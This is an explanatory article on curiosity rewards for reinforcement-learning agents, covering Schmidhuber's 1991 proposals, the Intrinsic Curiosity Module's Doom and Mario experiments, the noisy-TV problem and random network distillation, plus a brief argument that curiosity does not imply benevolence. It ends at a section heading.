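# Curiosity as a reward for AI agents: prediction-error bonuses, the noisy-TV problem, and whether curiosity leads to care for others

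## What a curiosity reward is and why agents are given one

A curiosity reward is a score that a learning program computes for itself, in addition to any score its task provides. In the most common version, the score is high when the program encounters something it cannot yet predict and falls as that thing becomes familiar. Researchers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to make it explore when its task provides little or no feedback. The word "curiosity" also appears in the much broader claim that a highly curious AI would be good to people, but it may not mean the same thing there as it does in the algorithm.

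### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Often the agent has no direct access to the state and gets only an observation of it, such as a camera image or a game screen. A single screen can omit information such as which way a monster is moving, so in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) gave their agent the current frame and the previous three, and treated the four together as the state.

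The rule that links states to actions is the agent's policy. In current systems it is usually a neural network that takes in a state and puts out a probability for each available action. Learning means adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 350 steps from now adds only about 0.03 to the current return.

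Reinforcement learning theory does not specify where rewards come from. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, considers this an advantage because any bounded function from states to numbers can serve as the reward. A designer can therefore reward an agent for winning a game, keeping a battery charged, or finding something out.

### Why random exploration fails

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. This works when rewards are frequent, as with the running score of an arcade game, but fails when they are sparse.

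The standard illustration is a maze whose only reward is at the exit. Pathak and colleagues used one in the first-person game Doom. The maze has nine rooms linked by corridors, with a vest at a fixed spot. Reaching the vest earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt from start to finish). Every other step earns 0, and the episode ends after 2,100 steps if the agent hasn't reached the vest. The agent can move forward, left or right, or do nothing. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps.

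In a simpler case, someone who steps forward or backward at random along a straight corridor will typically be about $\sqrt{n}$ steps from the start after $n$ steps, or about 46 steps away after 2,100. The chance of getting 350 steps away at any point in those 2,100 steps is far below one in a billion. The Doom maze is not a straight corridor and its actions are different, so this probability does not apply to it, but random movement there also mostly undoes itself.

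Until the agent first finds the vest, every episode returns zero. An attempt that crossed eight rooms gets the same return as one that stayed against the first wall, so the returns give the algorithm no basis for favoring either. A designer could help by rewarding each step toward the vest, a technique called reward shaping, but that requires knowing where the vest is, and in many real tasks nobody can write a suitable reward function. Pathak and colleagues thought that hoping to reach the goal by chance was futile in all but the simplest environments. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) also list exploration under sparse rewards among the field's open problems, and offer intrinsic motivation as a way to address it.

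### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward is what the environment or its designer gives for doing the task: the 1 for the vest, the points in a game. Intrinsic reward is what the agent's own machinery computes, whatever the task. Most curious agents learn from a weighted sum of the two,

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t,$$

where $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward at step $t$, $r^i_t$ the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ a constant that the designer picks. In the maze, $r^e_t$ is zero at every step until the vest, so at first the policy learns from the second term alone. Some experiments drop the first term altogether and train on curiosity only.

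Even a small $\beta$ can give the agent a reason to avoid the vest. Suppose the bonus averages 0.5 a step and $\beta$ is 0.01. Over a full episode of 2,100 steps, the bonuses scaled by $\beta$ add up to 10.5 before discounting, about ten times the reward for the vest. Picking up the vest ends the episode, so the agent loses any remaining bonuses. The scheme can still work because the bonus should fade as the maze becomes familiar.

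The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the two terms, so it treats them alike. The engineer therefore does not need to build a separate mechanism for curiosity.

Psychologists made this distinction first. Barto describes experiments in which hungry rats, under some conditions, chose to explore unfamiliar spaces rather than eat, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The drive theories of the time, which held that animals act to relieve states such as hunger, thirst and pain, had trouble explaining this behavior. A learned association between exploring and food doesn't explain it either, because young animals explore too soon after birth to have formed one, and they keep exploring without further pairings of exploration with food.

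Barto doubts that a clean line separates the two kinds of reward in animals. He argues that, strictly, an animal's nervous system generates all of its reward signals, including those for eating. He prefers a continuum from behaviors such as eating, which directly affect survival and reproduction, to play and exploration, whose effects on them are less direct and less certain. He cites simulations in which Singh and colleagues searched for reward functions by scoring the agents trained on each one with a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. Functions that also rewarded exploration and play could produce fitter agents than functions that rewarded only the basic necessities. The line is easier to draw for an engineered agent, because the engineer knows which code produced each reward.

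### What the bonus can pay for

Designers have tried four main quantities.

- Novelty: the bonus is high in states that the agent has seldom visited and falls as the visits $N(s)$ mount up, for instance as $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$.
- Prediction error: a forward model $f$ predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and the bonus is the size of its mistake, $\|s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t)\|$. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the 2017 design of Pathak and colleagues, belongs here, though it compares compressed descriptions of the states in place of the raw images.
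- Learning progress: the bonus is the improvement in the agent's predictions, so a large error that stays large earns nothing.
- Information gain: the bonus measures how far new data change the agent's beliefs about how its world works. In a version from 1995 that *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) describes, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the agent's estimates before and after an experience.

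Learning progress and information gain are closely related, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes, and some methods treat one as an approximation of the other. They differ from novelty and prediction error when the environment is partly random. Suppose a display in the maze shows a new random ten-digit number at every step. The agent has never seen nearly any of these numbers before, so novelty stays high if each number counts as a new state, and prediction error stays high too. But the agent's predictions do not improve, and once it has learned that the digits are random, its beliefs hardly change. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, makes the same distinction, saying that novelty and prediction error tend to make agents stare at noise and learning progress does not.

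### Uncertainty that learning removes, and uncertainty that it does not

Statisticians distinguish between epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data is collected. A reader's uncertainty about what happens on page 200 of an unread book is epistemic, because reading the book removes it. Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, and is as great after a thousand tosses as after none. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, a forward model's best guess is 0.5, and the squared error of that guess is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses it has trained on.

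An exploring agent should seek out epistemic uncertainty, the kind it can reduce by learning. But prediction error is a single number that also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. An agent rewarded for the whole error can therefore end up watching a source of pure noise, which is the noisy-TV problem. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) says that a direct estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be the ideal basis for a curious agent, but that nobody had a tractable way to compute one for data as rich as images.

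The two categories do not quite cover the problems that arise in practice. A good pseudorandom number generator involves no chance, and anyone who had the program and its starting value could predict every digit. But a small neural network will never learn to predict them, so an agent that relies on one cannot distinguish the digits from the results of coin flips.

### Schmidhuber's two proposals of 1991

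The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both error-based rewards, and saw the problem with the earlier one, within a year. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) dates the two conference papers to February and November 1991.

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) sets out a reward for raw prediction error. Schmidhuber dates the idea to 1990, when he described it in a technical report. One network, the world model, learns to predict what the environment will do. A second network, the controller, picks the actions and earns a reward whenever the outcome differs from the prediction. As the world model improves, the reward for a given situation shrinks and the controller moves on, which is the "boredom" of the title.

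Rewarding prediction error assumes that high error will soon fall. Schmidhuber later called this assumption implicit and optimistic in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005). It fails where the world is random or where the world model lacks the computational power to learn the pattern. For this reason, Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) rewarded the controller for improvement in the world model's predictions instead.

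He tested it with an agent in a world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic, and measured the model's error on the deterministic ones. That error fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the world was tiny, the tenfold speedup was the best case, and the comparison was with random search. The paper did not compare rewarding improvement with rewarding raw error, so the experiment does not show how much the correction itself helped.

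Researchers kept using the February reward, prediction error, even after the November proposal to reward learning progress instead. Pathak and colleagues knew of the November proposal in 2017 but still chose prediction error because, they said, nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. In much of the later research, people have tried either to fix the problems with the February reward or to make the November one feasible to compute.

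### Three things called curiosity

So far, "curiosity" has meant a bonus term in the reward formula used during training. The designer can delete this term when training ends, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer uses it.

Training can also leave behind a habit of exploring, which is a property of the policy. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros with the curiosity bonus and no reward from the game. It got through a significant portion of the level, and it explored later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch. Their Doom agent learned to walk along corridors where an untrained one bumps into walls, and it still did so on a new map with new textures. But a bonus does not guarantee such a habit, since an agent that spends its training in front of a noise source receives the bonus throughout and learns to stand still.

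When people call someone curious, they usually mean that the person wants knowledge for its own sake. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, quotes a definition that researchers still use, "the intrinsic desire to know". Neither a curiosity bonus nor a habit of exploring establishes that a system has this desire. Schmidhuber's 2005 paper mentions learning machines that could in principle work out for themselves whether building a world model is useful in a given environment, and act accordingly. Such a machine might explore tirelessly but would stop as soon as exploring was no longer useful. Until then, an observer would find it hard to distinguish from a machine that sought knowledge for its own sake.

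### Ends and means

That last contrast is an instance of an old philosophical distinction between valuing something as a means, for what it leads to, and valuing it as an end, for itself. A beekeeper may look after her bees for the honey she sells, because she cares how they fare, or for both reasons. Her conduct may look the same in every case while honey sells well, but if the price collapses, she still has a reason to look after the bees only if she cares how they fare.

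In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" describes only where a reward comes from, not whether the agent values something as an end. In the Doom maze, the designer adds the intrinsic reward as a means, because it helps the agent find the vest. Evolution likewise favoured exploration because it helps animals survive. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, point out that knowing more than the present situation requires is an advantage if the situation may change. Yet animals such as the rat on the electrified grid explore for the sake of exploring, not to improve their chances of reproducing. What a creature values can therefore differ from what the process that produced it selects for.

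A system with benevolent motivation values the welfare of others for its own sake, so it would still care how people fare if their welfare served none of its other purposes. Curiosity about people, even when it is an end in itself, is a desire to know about them rather than a concern for their welfare. An entomologist, for example, can be fascinated by beetles all her life and still pin thousands of them. Anyone who expects a curious AI to be kind therefore needs a further argument that its curiosity about people would lead it to care about their welfare.

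## How the Intrinsic Curiosity Module turns prediction error into reward

Anyone who builds a prediction-error bonus has to decide what the agent should predict. If it has to predict every pixel of the next image, the bonus can keep rewarding it for watching things that don't matter to it. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model, and the position of each leaf in the next image is even harder to predict, so the error and the bonus stay high however long the agent watches. But the leaves have no effect on the agent, and it gains nothing by learning about them.

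Pathak and colleagues therefore wanted the agent to predict only the parts of the scene that concern it. They divided everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by another agent), and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. They argued that a good feature space would describe the first two groups and leave out the third. An engineer could design such a feature space by hand for one game but would have to start again for the next, so the researchers looked for a way to learn it from the agent's own experience.

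### How the module learns what to leave out

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) consists of three neural networks: an encoder, an inverse model and a forward model. They learn from the agent's steps, each of which yields a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. Nobody has to label these data, because the software already records each action.

The encoder, written $\phi$, compresses a state into a shorter list of numbers called features. In the Doom experiments, a state is four grayscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, and the encoder reduces them to 288. It uses four convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters that pick out local patterns such as edges.

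The inverse model takes in the features of two successive states, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and puts out a probability for each action that the agent might have taken between them. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy

$$L_I = -\ln p(a_t),$$

where $p(a_t)$ is the probability it gave to the action that the agent really took. With the four actions in Doom, an inverse model that gives each of them 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gives the right action 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11.

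Reducing this loss shapes the feature space because it changes the encoder as well as the inverse model. When the agent steps left, the walls shift right on its screen. The inverse model needs the walls' positions to infer that the agent went left, so the encoder has to preserve them. The positions of any leaves in the scene wouldn't help identify the action, so the encoder could drop them without raising the loss.

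The forward model takes in the features of the present state and the action, and predicts the features of the next state:

$$\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) = f(\phi(s_t), a_t).$$

Its loss is half the squared distance between this prediction and the features that the encoder computes once the next state arrives,

$$L_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2,$$

and the bonus is the same quantity multiplied by a positive constant $\eta$:

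$$r^i_t = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2.$$

### One step with numbers

Suppose that the encoder had only two features and that $\eta$ were 1. The agent goes through a doorway for the first time. The forward model predicted the features (0.6, 0.2), and the actual features turn out to be (1.0, 0.5). The prediction is off by 0.4 and 0.3, so

$$r^i_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4^2 + 0.3^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.125.$$

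The forward model then trains on this step and others like it. When the agent next uses the doorway, the prediction is (0.9, 0.5), only the first feature is off, and the bonus is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^2) = 0.005$. The doorway now pays a twenty-fifth of what it paid before, and the policy can earn more elsewhere. (The example assumes that the encoder stayed the same between the two visits. In a real run the encoder is learning too, so the actual features also shift.)

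The bonus is the forward model's loss multiplied by $\eta$. The policy learns to increase this loss, while the forward model learns to reduce it. Once the forward model is accurate enough, the bonus goes to zero and the agent has only the extrinsic reward to learn from, as Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) point out in *RIDE*. This isn't a problem in the maze if the agent has already found the vest.

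### Training everything together

Pathak and colleagues write the whole training problem as a single expression to minimise:

$$\min_{\theta_P,\,\theta_I,\,\theta_F}\Big[-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-\beta)\,L_I + \beta\,L_F\Big].$$

The symbols $\theta_P$, $\theta_I$ and $\theta_F$ are the adjustable parameters of the policy, the inverse model (with the encoder) and the forward model. The first term is the policy's expected total reward, with a minus sign because training should increase the reward and decrease the losses. The constant $\lambda$, which is 0.1 in the experiments, sets the weight of this term relative to the other two.

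In this expression, $\beta$ sets the balance between the module's two training losses. In the earlier reward formula, $\beta$ weighted the bonus against the extrinsic reward. In the ICM, $\eta$ does that, and the total reward is $r_t = r^i_t + r^e_t$. Pathak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2, which gives the inverse loss a weight of 0.8 and the forward loss 0.2. At the doorway, if the inverse model had given the right action a probability of 0.9, the weighted losses would add up to $0.8 \times 0.105 + 0.2 \times 0.125$, or about 0.109. RLlib, a library in the open-source machine-learning toolkit Ray, includes the module and uses $\beta$ in the same way.

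The forward loss would not be enough on its own, because an encoder that turned every screen into (0, 0) would make the next features perfectly predictable. The forward loss and the bonus would then both be zero everywhere from the start. But the inverse model would have no information about the action, so with four equally frequent actions its loss could not fall below 1.39, which adds 1.11 to the expression after weighting. Training therefore moves the encoder away from this solution.

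An encoder trained on the reward could also inflate the bonus by scaling up its features. If every feature and prediction in the doorway example doubled, the actual features would be (2.0, 1.0), the prediction (1.2, 0.4) and the bonus 0.5, four times as large, although the agent had seen nothing new. Raileanu and Rocktäschel, who reuse the ICM's encoder for a bonus of their own, prevent this by using the reward to train only the policy, which has its own internal representation of the state. The reward does not train the encoder, the inverse model or the forward model.

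Pathak and colleagues give no value for $\eta$ in the paper, though the size of the bonus relative to the reward of 1 for the vest depends on it. Anyone rebuilding the module has to take the value from the released code or tune it.

### Finding the vest

The main test used the maze with the vest, which runs in VizDoom, a version of Doom for AI research. Pathak and colleagues varied where the agent started. In the "dense" setting, each episode began at one of 17 places scattered over the map, some close to the vest. In the "sparse" setting, the agent always began in a room about 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, and in the "very sparse" setting, in a room about 350 steps away.

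All the agents in this comparison learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard algorithm in which several copies of the agent play at once and update a shared policy. Here there were twenty copies. One agent had no curiosity and explored by occasionally taking random actions. Another had the ICM. A third had no inverse model, so its forward model predicted the pixels of the next image, and its bonus was the error in that prediction. Comparing it with the ICM agent shows what the learned features contribute. Each agent had three training runs from different random starting values.

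In the dense setting, the ICM agent learned much faster than the agent without curiosity, and the pixel version did worse than the ICM. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the different wall textures at the starting places made the pixels harder to learn. In the sparse setting, every episode began in front of the same walls, so predicting pixels was easier. The ICM and the pixel version learned at about the same rate there, while the agent without curiosity failed. In the very sparse setting, the ICM agent achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, while the pixel version and the agent without curiosity never found the vest.

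The 66% success rate represents two successes in three runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 99%. The result shows that the ICM can solve a task on which the other two agents failed every time, but three runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed.

In the sparse setting, Pathak and colleagues also compared the ICM with agents trained with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. One of these agents used VIME, a curiosity reward based on information gain.

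| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no curiosity | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRPO, no curiosity | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| TRPO with VIME | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| A3C with ICM | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The table doesn't establish a decisive win for the ICM, because the two TRPO rows come from a different experiment, in *EX2* (Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, 2017). Fu and colleagues write that they made the task especially hard by starting the agent in the room farthest from the goal. Pathak and colleagues used the farthest room as the start in their very sparse setting. If the two starts were the same, VIME's 46.1% should be compared with the ICM's two successes in three runs in that setting. The table also omits the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, which scored between 74% and 79% on their task. The base algorithms differ too, and TRPO beat A3C when neither had a curiosity bonus, so the table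 doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

In a more informative check in the sparse setting, Pathak and colleagues replaced the module with a random number generator and used its output as the agent's bonus. They tried uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian distributions with a range of parameters, and none of these agents reached the vest. So the ICM does not help merely by making the reward vary from step to step.

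Other teams have since run the ICM in the same maze. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues paired their own version of the ICM with PPO (proximal policy optimization), another standard learning algorithm. It reached a 100% success rate in all three settings, again with three runs each. In *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019), Yang, Chiang and colleagues used the released code with A3C. Their ICM agent reached the vest in the sparse and very sparse settings, though its performance sometimes dropped again later in training, and the pixel version again failed in the very sparse setting. In *Image Augmentation Based Momentum Memory Intrinsic Reward for Sparse Reward Visual Scenes* (2022), PPO solved the very sparse setting with the ICM but failed without it. Together these results make up for much of the weakness of the original three runs,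 but they all come from one fixed maze, and Savinov and colleagues also tuned their settings on it.

### A screen that is 40% noise

By the reasoning in the leaves example, the ICM should ignore changes that have nothing to do with the agent. To test this, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise and repeated the sparse task. The pixel version, which had solved the task without the noise, now struggled, but the ICM agent still found the vest. How reliably it did so is slightly unclear, because the paper's text reports a perfect score while the graph's caption says it succeeded "most of the times".

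A rough calculation shows why noise hurts the pixel version so much. Forty percent of a 42-by-42 frame is about 706 pixels. If each takes a new random value between 0 and 1 in every frame, the best prediction is always 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12. The noise therefore adds about 59 to the total squared error at every step, and training can't reduce it. This amount also fluctuates from frame to frame, and the extra reward for entering an unfamiliar room has to be noticeable despite those fluctuations. The ICM's features can leave out the noise because it carries no information about the agent's last action.

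The noise covered the same part of the screen wherever the agent went, so every place in the maze had the same amount. The test therefore shows that the ICM can filter out a distraction that is always there. Features learned by an inverse model face a harder case when the agent can approach the noise or leave it, or when its own actions set the noise off, and the test did not cover these conditions.

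### Exploring with no task reward

Pathak and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. In Doom, such an agent often crossed the whole map to the rooms farthest from its start. The published evidence for this is five maps with the visited rooms colored in, three from the curious agent and two from an agent that moved randomly.

Savinov and colleagues quantified the same ability and got a much worse result. They used mazes whose layout and textures changed from episode to episode, removed all task reward, and scored agents by the area they covered. Over 30 runs, PPO with the ICM averaged 72, compared with 191 for PPO without a bonus. The ICM agent's coverage rose early in training and then fell, partly because it kept firing its weapon, which produced views it could not predict. But even when the agents could not fire, PPO with the ICM still covered less, at 87 compared with 217.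 From videos, Savinov and colleagues guessed that the ICM agent stayed close to textured walls, where a small movement changes the view most. The good coverage that Pathak and colleagues saw may therefore depend on a maze that stays the same between episodes, or on other details of their setup.

The second environment was Super Mario Bros, where the agent chose among 14 button combinations and received no reward from the game. It learned to cross more than 30% of Level 1. A pit 38% of the way through stopped it, because Mario can clear the pit only with a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that gets the sequence wrong dies, so it never sees the ground beyond the pit or earns a bonus there. This is the sparse-reward problem again, since the agent has to reach a new place by chance before the curiosity bonus can reinforce the actions that led there.

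### Taking the policy to new levels

Because the game gave no reward, Pathak and colleagues could test whether an agent had learned to explore or had only memorised Level 1. They ran the Level 1 policy on Levels 2 and 3, first without further training and then after more training on the curiosity bonus alone. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each level, also on the bonus alone. The table gives the mean distance Mario covered, with its standard error.

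| Level | Policy | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from scratch, 1.5 million iterations | 711 ± 59 |
| 2 | Level 1 policy, unchanged | 32 ± 4 |
| 2 | Level 1 policy, 1.5 million more | 466 ± 38 |
| 2 | from scratch, 1.5 million | 400 ± 22 |
| 2 | from scratch, 3.5 million | 456 ± 33 |
| 3 | Level 1 policy, unchanged | 319 ± 10 |
| 3 | Level 1 policy, 1.5 million more | 98 ± 17 |
| 3 | from scratch, 1.5 million | 12 ± 3 |
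| 3 | from scratch, 5.0 million | 42 ± 6 |

On Level 3, the unchanged policy from Level 1 went more than seven times as far as an agent trained on Level 3 for 5 million iterations. The two levels have different layouts and enemies, so the policy must have learned something more general than a route. On Level 2 it made almost no progress. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the level's appearance, because Level 2 takes place at night and the other two in daylight.

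Further training on Level 2 fixed the problem, and Pathak and colleagues say it also beat training from scratch for longer than both phases combined (3.5 million iterations against 3 million). The mean distances, 466 and 456, give little support for that comparison because they differ by less than either standard error. The transferred policy has a clearer lead in the share of attempts that got past a distance of 600 (43% against 28%), but fewer of its attempts got past 200 (64% against 70%). The original table also contains at least one error. For Level 1, it lists slightly more attempts past 600 than past 400, which is impossible.

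On Level 3, further training made the policy worse, and the mean distance fell from 319 to 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent reached a point it could not get past, and by then its forward model already predicted everything before that point. The bonus dropped almost to zero, and the policy slowly deteriorated as it kept updating on that weak signal. They compare this to boredom. Unlike the maze, Level 3 had no other reward to maintain the policy once the bonus ran out.

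Pathak and colleagues tested transfer in Doom using a task reward. They trained an agent on one map with curiosity alone, moved it to the very sparse setting on a map with a different layout and textures, and then let it learn from the vest reward. It learned faster and scored higher than an ICM agent that started from scratch on the second map. The pixel version of ICM failed completely. A later study, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, also found that learned features seemed to transfer to new Mario levels better than random ones, although random features were enough for many games.

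### What affects the agent but does not depend on it

Pathak and colleagues wanted features for both the things the agent controls and the things that can affect it, but the inverse loss secures only the first. It trains the encoder to keep information that helps identify the agent's last action. A car that someone else is driving usually provides no such information, even if it is about to run the agent over. Fu and colleagues noticed this at the time, writing that the ICM has no mechanism for novel events "that do not correlate with the agent's actions". Pathak and colleagues' explanation of why the module ignores distractions such as the leaves also applies to the car, since they say that nothing encourages the features to represent what the agent's actions do not influence.

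The forward loss can make matters worse by favoring an encoder that leaves out unpredictable things. For example, an agent might step one place left or right along a street while a car moves one place left or right at random. One encoder keeps only the agent's position, and another keeps both positions. Either lets the inverse model identify every action, so the inverse loss can be zero for both. The forward loss can also be zero for the encoder that keeps only the agent's position. For the other encoder, the best prediction is that the car stays where it is, which is always wrong by 1, so the forward loss is 0.5 and adds 0.1 to the training objective after weighting. If the forward loss trains the encoder, as it does in Raileanu and Rocktäschel's account of the ICM, training will favor the encoder that leaves out the car. If only the inverse loss trains it, training favors neither. The numbers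 would be the same if the car were a leaf, so the module can't treat the two differently.

Some things that affect the agent will get into the features anyway. If the car could push the agent along the street, the inverse model would have to distinguish a push from a step, and the car's position would help. An encoder may also retain details that no loss requires. But the design guarantees neither, and it can also miss delayed effects of the agent's own actions. If a door opens ten seconds after the agent pulls a lever, the opening doesn't help identify the action the agent is taking when the door opens.

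The white-noise test doesn't address this gap, because the noise could not affect the agent. Mario's enemies can affect it, and the agent learned to dodge and kill them, but that doesn't show that the ICM's features represented them. The policy has its own network, which takes the whole screen as input, and dying cut the agent off from new parts of the level. The agent could therefore have learned to avoid enemies even if the forward model never predicted one.

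## Choosing what the agent predicts and how it trains on the bonus

The ICM trains its encoder to keep whatever helps identify the agent's last action, but a forward model can also predict in other feature spaces. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), which Pathak co-wrote, compared four feature spaces. The agents learned with PPO from the prediction-error bonus alone, so that differences between them would come from the features.

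### Three criteria for a feature space

The researchers wanted features to be compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features are few and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easier to predict. Sufficient features include everything important, because the agent gets no bonus for discovering something that its features omit. Stable features stay the same for the same image throughout training. The bonus for a doorway has to change as the forward model learns. If the encoder is changing too, the bonus also shifts for reasons unrelated to how familiar the doorway is, which makes it harder for the policy to learn from the bonus.

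| Feature space | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | no | yes | yes |
| Fixed random features | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Autoencoder features | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse-dynamics features | yes | maybe | no |

Pixels lose no information, but there are thousands of them and many are irrelevant. Fixed random features come from an encoder that keeps its random starting weights, so the features are stable but may not preserve what matters. The study's variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and learns to redraw the image from it, so the code has to describe most of what is visible, which can include noise. Inverse-dynamics features, which the ICM learns, may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect, such as the car in the earlier example.

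No candidate clearly meets all three criteria. Training an encoder in advance and then freezing it would keep learned features stable, but this requires images from the whole game, and an agent that collects them by acting at random mostly sees the area near its starting point.

### Why random features work, and where learned ones do better

An untrained network can work as an encoder because even a random weighted sum of the pixels changes when Mario moves, and a few hundred such sums can distinguish most screens of a simple game. Random features also never change during training, which makes them easier for the forward model to learn to predict. In the study, they did about as well as inverse-dynamics features, which beat them in 55% of the Atari games. Pixels did badly everywhere, and autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable.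 The researchers thought random features succeeded because these games are visually simple, and expected learned features to matter more in complex environments.

Learned features had an advantage when the agent moved to a new level. The researchers trained agents on Mario's Level 1-1 and then continued training on another level, always on curiosity alone. Both kinds of feature helped on Level 1-2, which has the same daytime colours. On Level 1-3, which the paper describes as a night level, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from its earlier training. (Pathak and colleagues had described Level 2 as the night level.)

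The paper does not explain the difference, but the encoders' designs suggest a reason. A random encoder responds to the colour of the sky as readily as to Mario, so a change from day to night alters all its features at once, and the forward model has to relearn how to predict them. The inverse-dynamics encoder is less likely to represent the sky, which doesn't help identify the agent's action, and it can adapt to the new colours as it trains. The result comes from one pair of levels in one game, and the researchers called for more tests.

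### Random network distillation

Three of the same researchers then found a way to do without the forward model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used two networks that each take in a single observation and put out a list of numbers. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $\hat{f}$ trains to reproduce the target's output. (Machine-learning researchers call training one network to copy another "distillation".) The bonus in random network distillation (RND) is the squared difference between the two outputs for the observation that the agent has just reached:

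$$r^i_t = \|\hat{f}(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1})\|^2.$$

After the agent has played for a while, the predictor trains on the images the agent collected. Its output moves closer to the target's for those and similar images, so the agent earns a smaller bonus in familiar places. It earns a large bonus in a new room because the predictor has not trained on anything like it. The target's output has no meaning of its own and only gives the predictor something to learn about each image.

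Suppose an agent can toss a coin and see the result on its screen. A forward model can never learn to predict the result. The RND predictor, however, takes the new observation as input and predicts the target's output, which is always the same for the same observation. If the target outputs 0.7 for the picture of heads and −0.2 for the picture of tails, the predictor can learn both numbers, and the bonus for tossing the coin then drops to almost nothing. The coin is an easy case, though, because it has only two faces.

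Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training on similar data, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the information or capacity to give the answer, and a training process that misses the best solution. Only the lack of training data indicates that something is new. RND removes the randomness because its target is fixed. It also removes the shortage of information and capacity, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor can copy. Imperfect training can still add error.

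They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images. The zeros represented states an agent has seen many times, and the other digit represented states it has rarely visited. The more examples of the other digit the predictor had trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit, so the error can indicate how much similar data the predictor has seen.

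The test also addresses the objection that an RND predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly. The predictor would then have no error anywhere, and the agent would get no bonus even in rooms it had never entered. Ordinary training on the digits did not produce such a predictor, but digits are much simpler than game screens, and no agent chose what the predictor saw next.

To isolate the effect of the prediction task, Burda and colleagues built an agent that differed from RND only in that task. Its predictor received the current observation and the action and had to predict the target's output for the next observation, which made it a forward model with random features. This agent did worse than RND on three of six hard Atari games and about equally well on the other three. The researchers also tried rewarding an agent for an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the current image,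 a task that, like RND's, has a fixed answer. That agent did better than one without a bonus but worse than RND.

The RND bonus is only a rough substitute for counting visits. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) identifies two flaws. Before any training, the gap between the two networks' outputs is larger for some states than for others, so the agent prefers certain new places for no good reason. Late in training, the remaining bonuses do not match how often the agent has visited each state. The proposed remedy is to train the predictor on a random distribution of targets and calculate the bonus from statistics of that distribution. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) takes a similar approach, drawing target outputs from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent,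 which may not be true in practice because networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states.

### Keeping the bonus and the images on a steady scale

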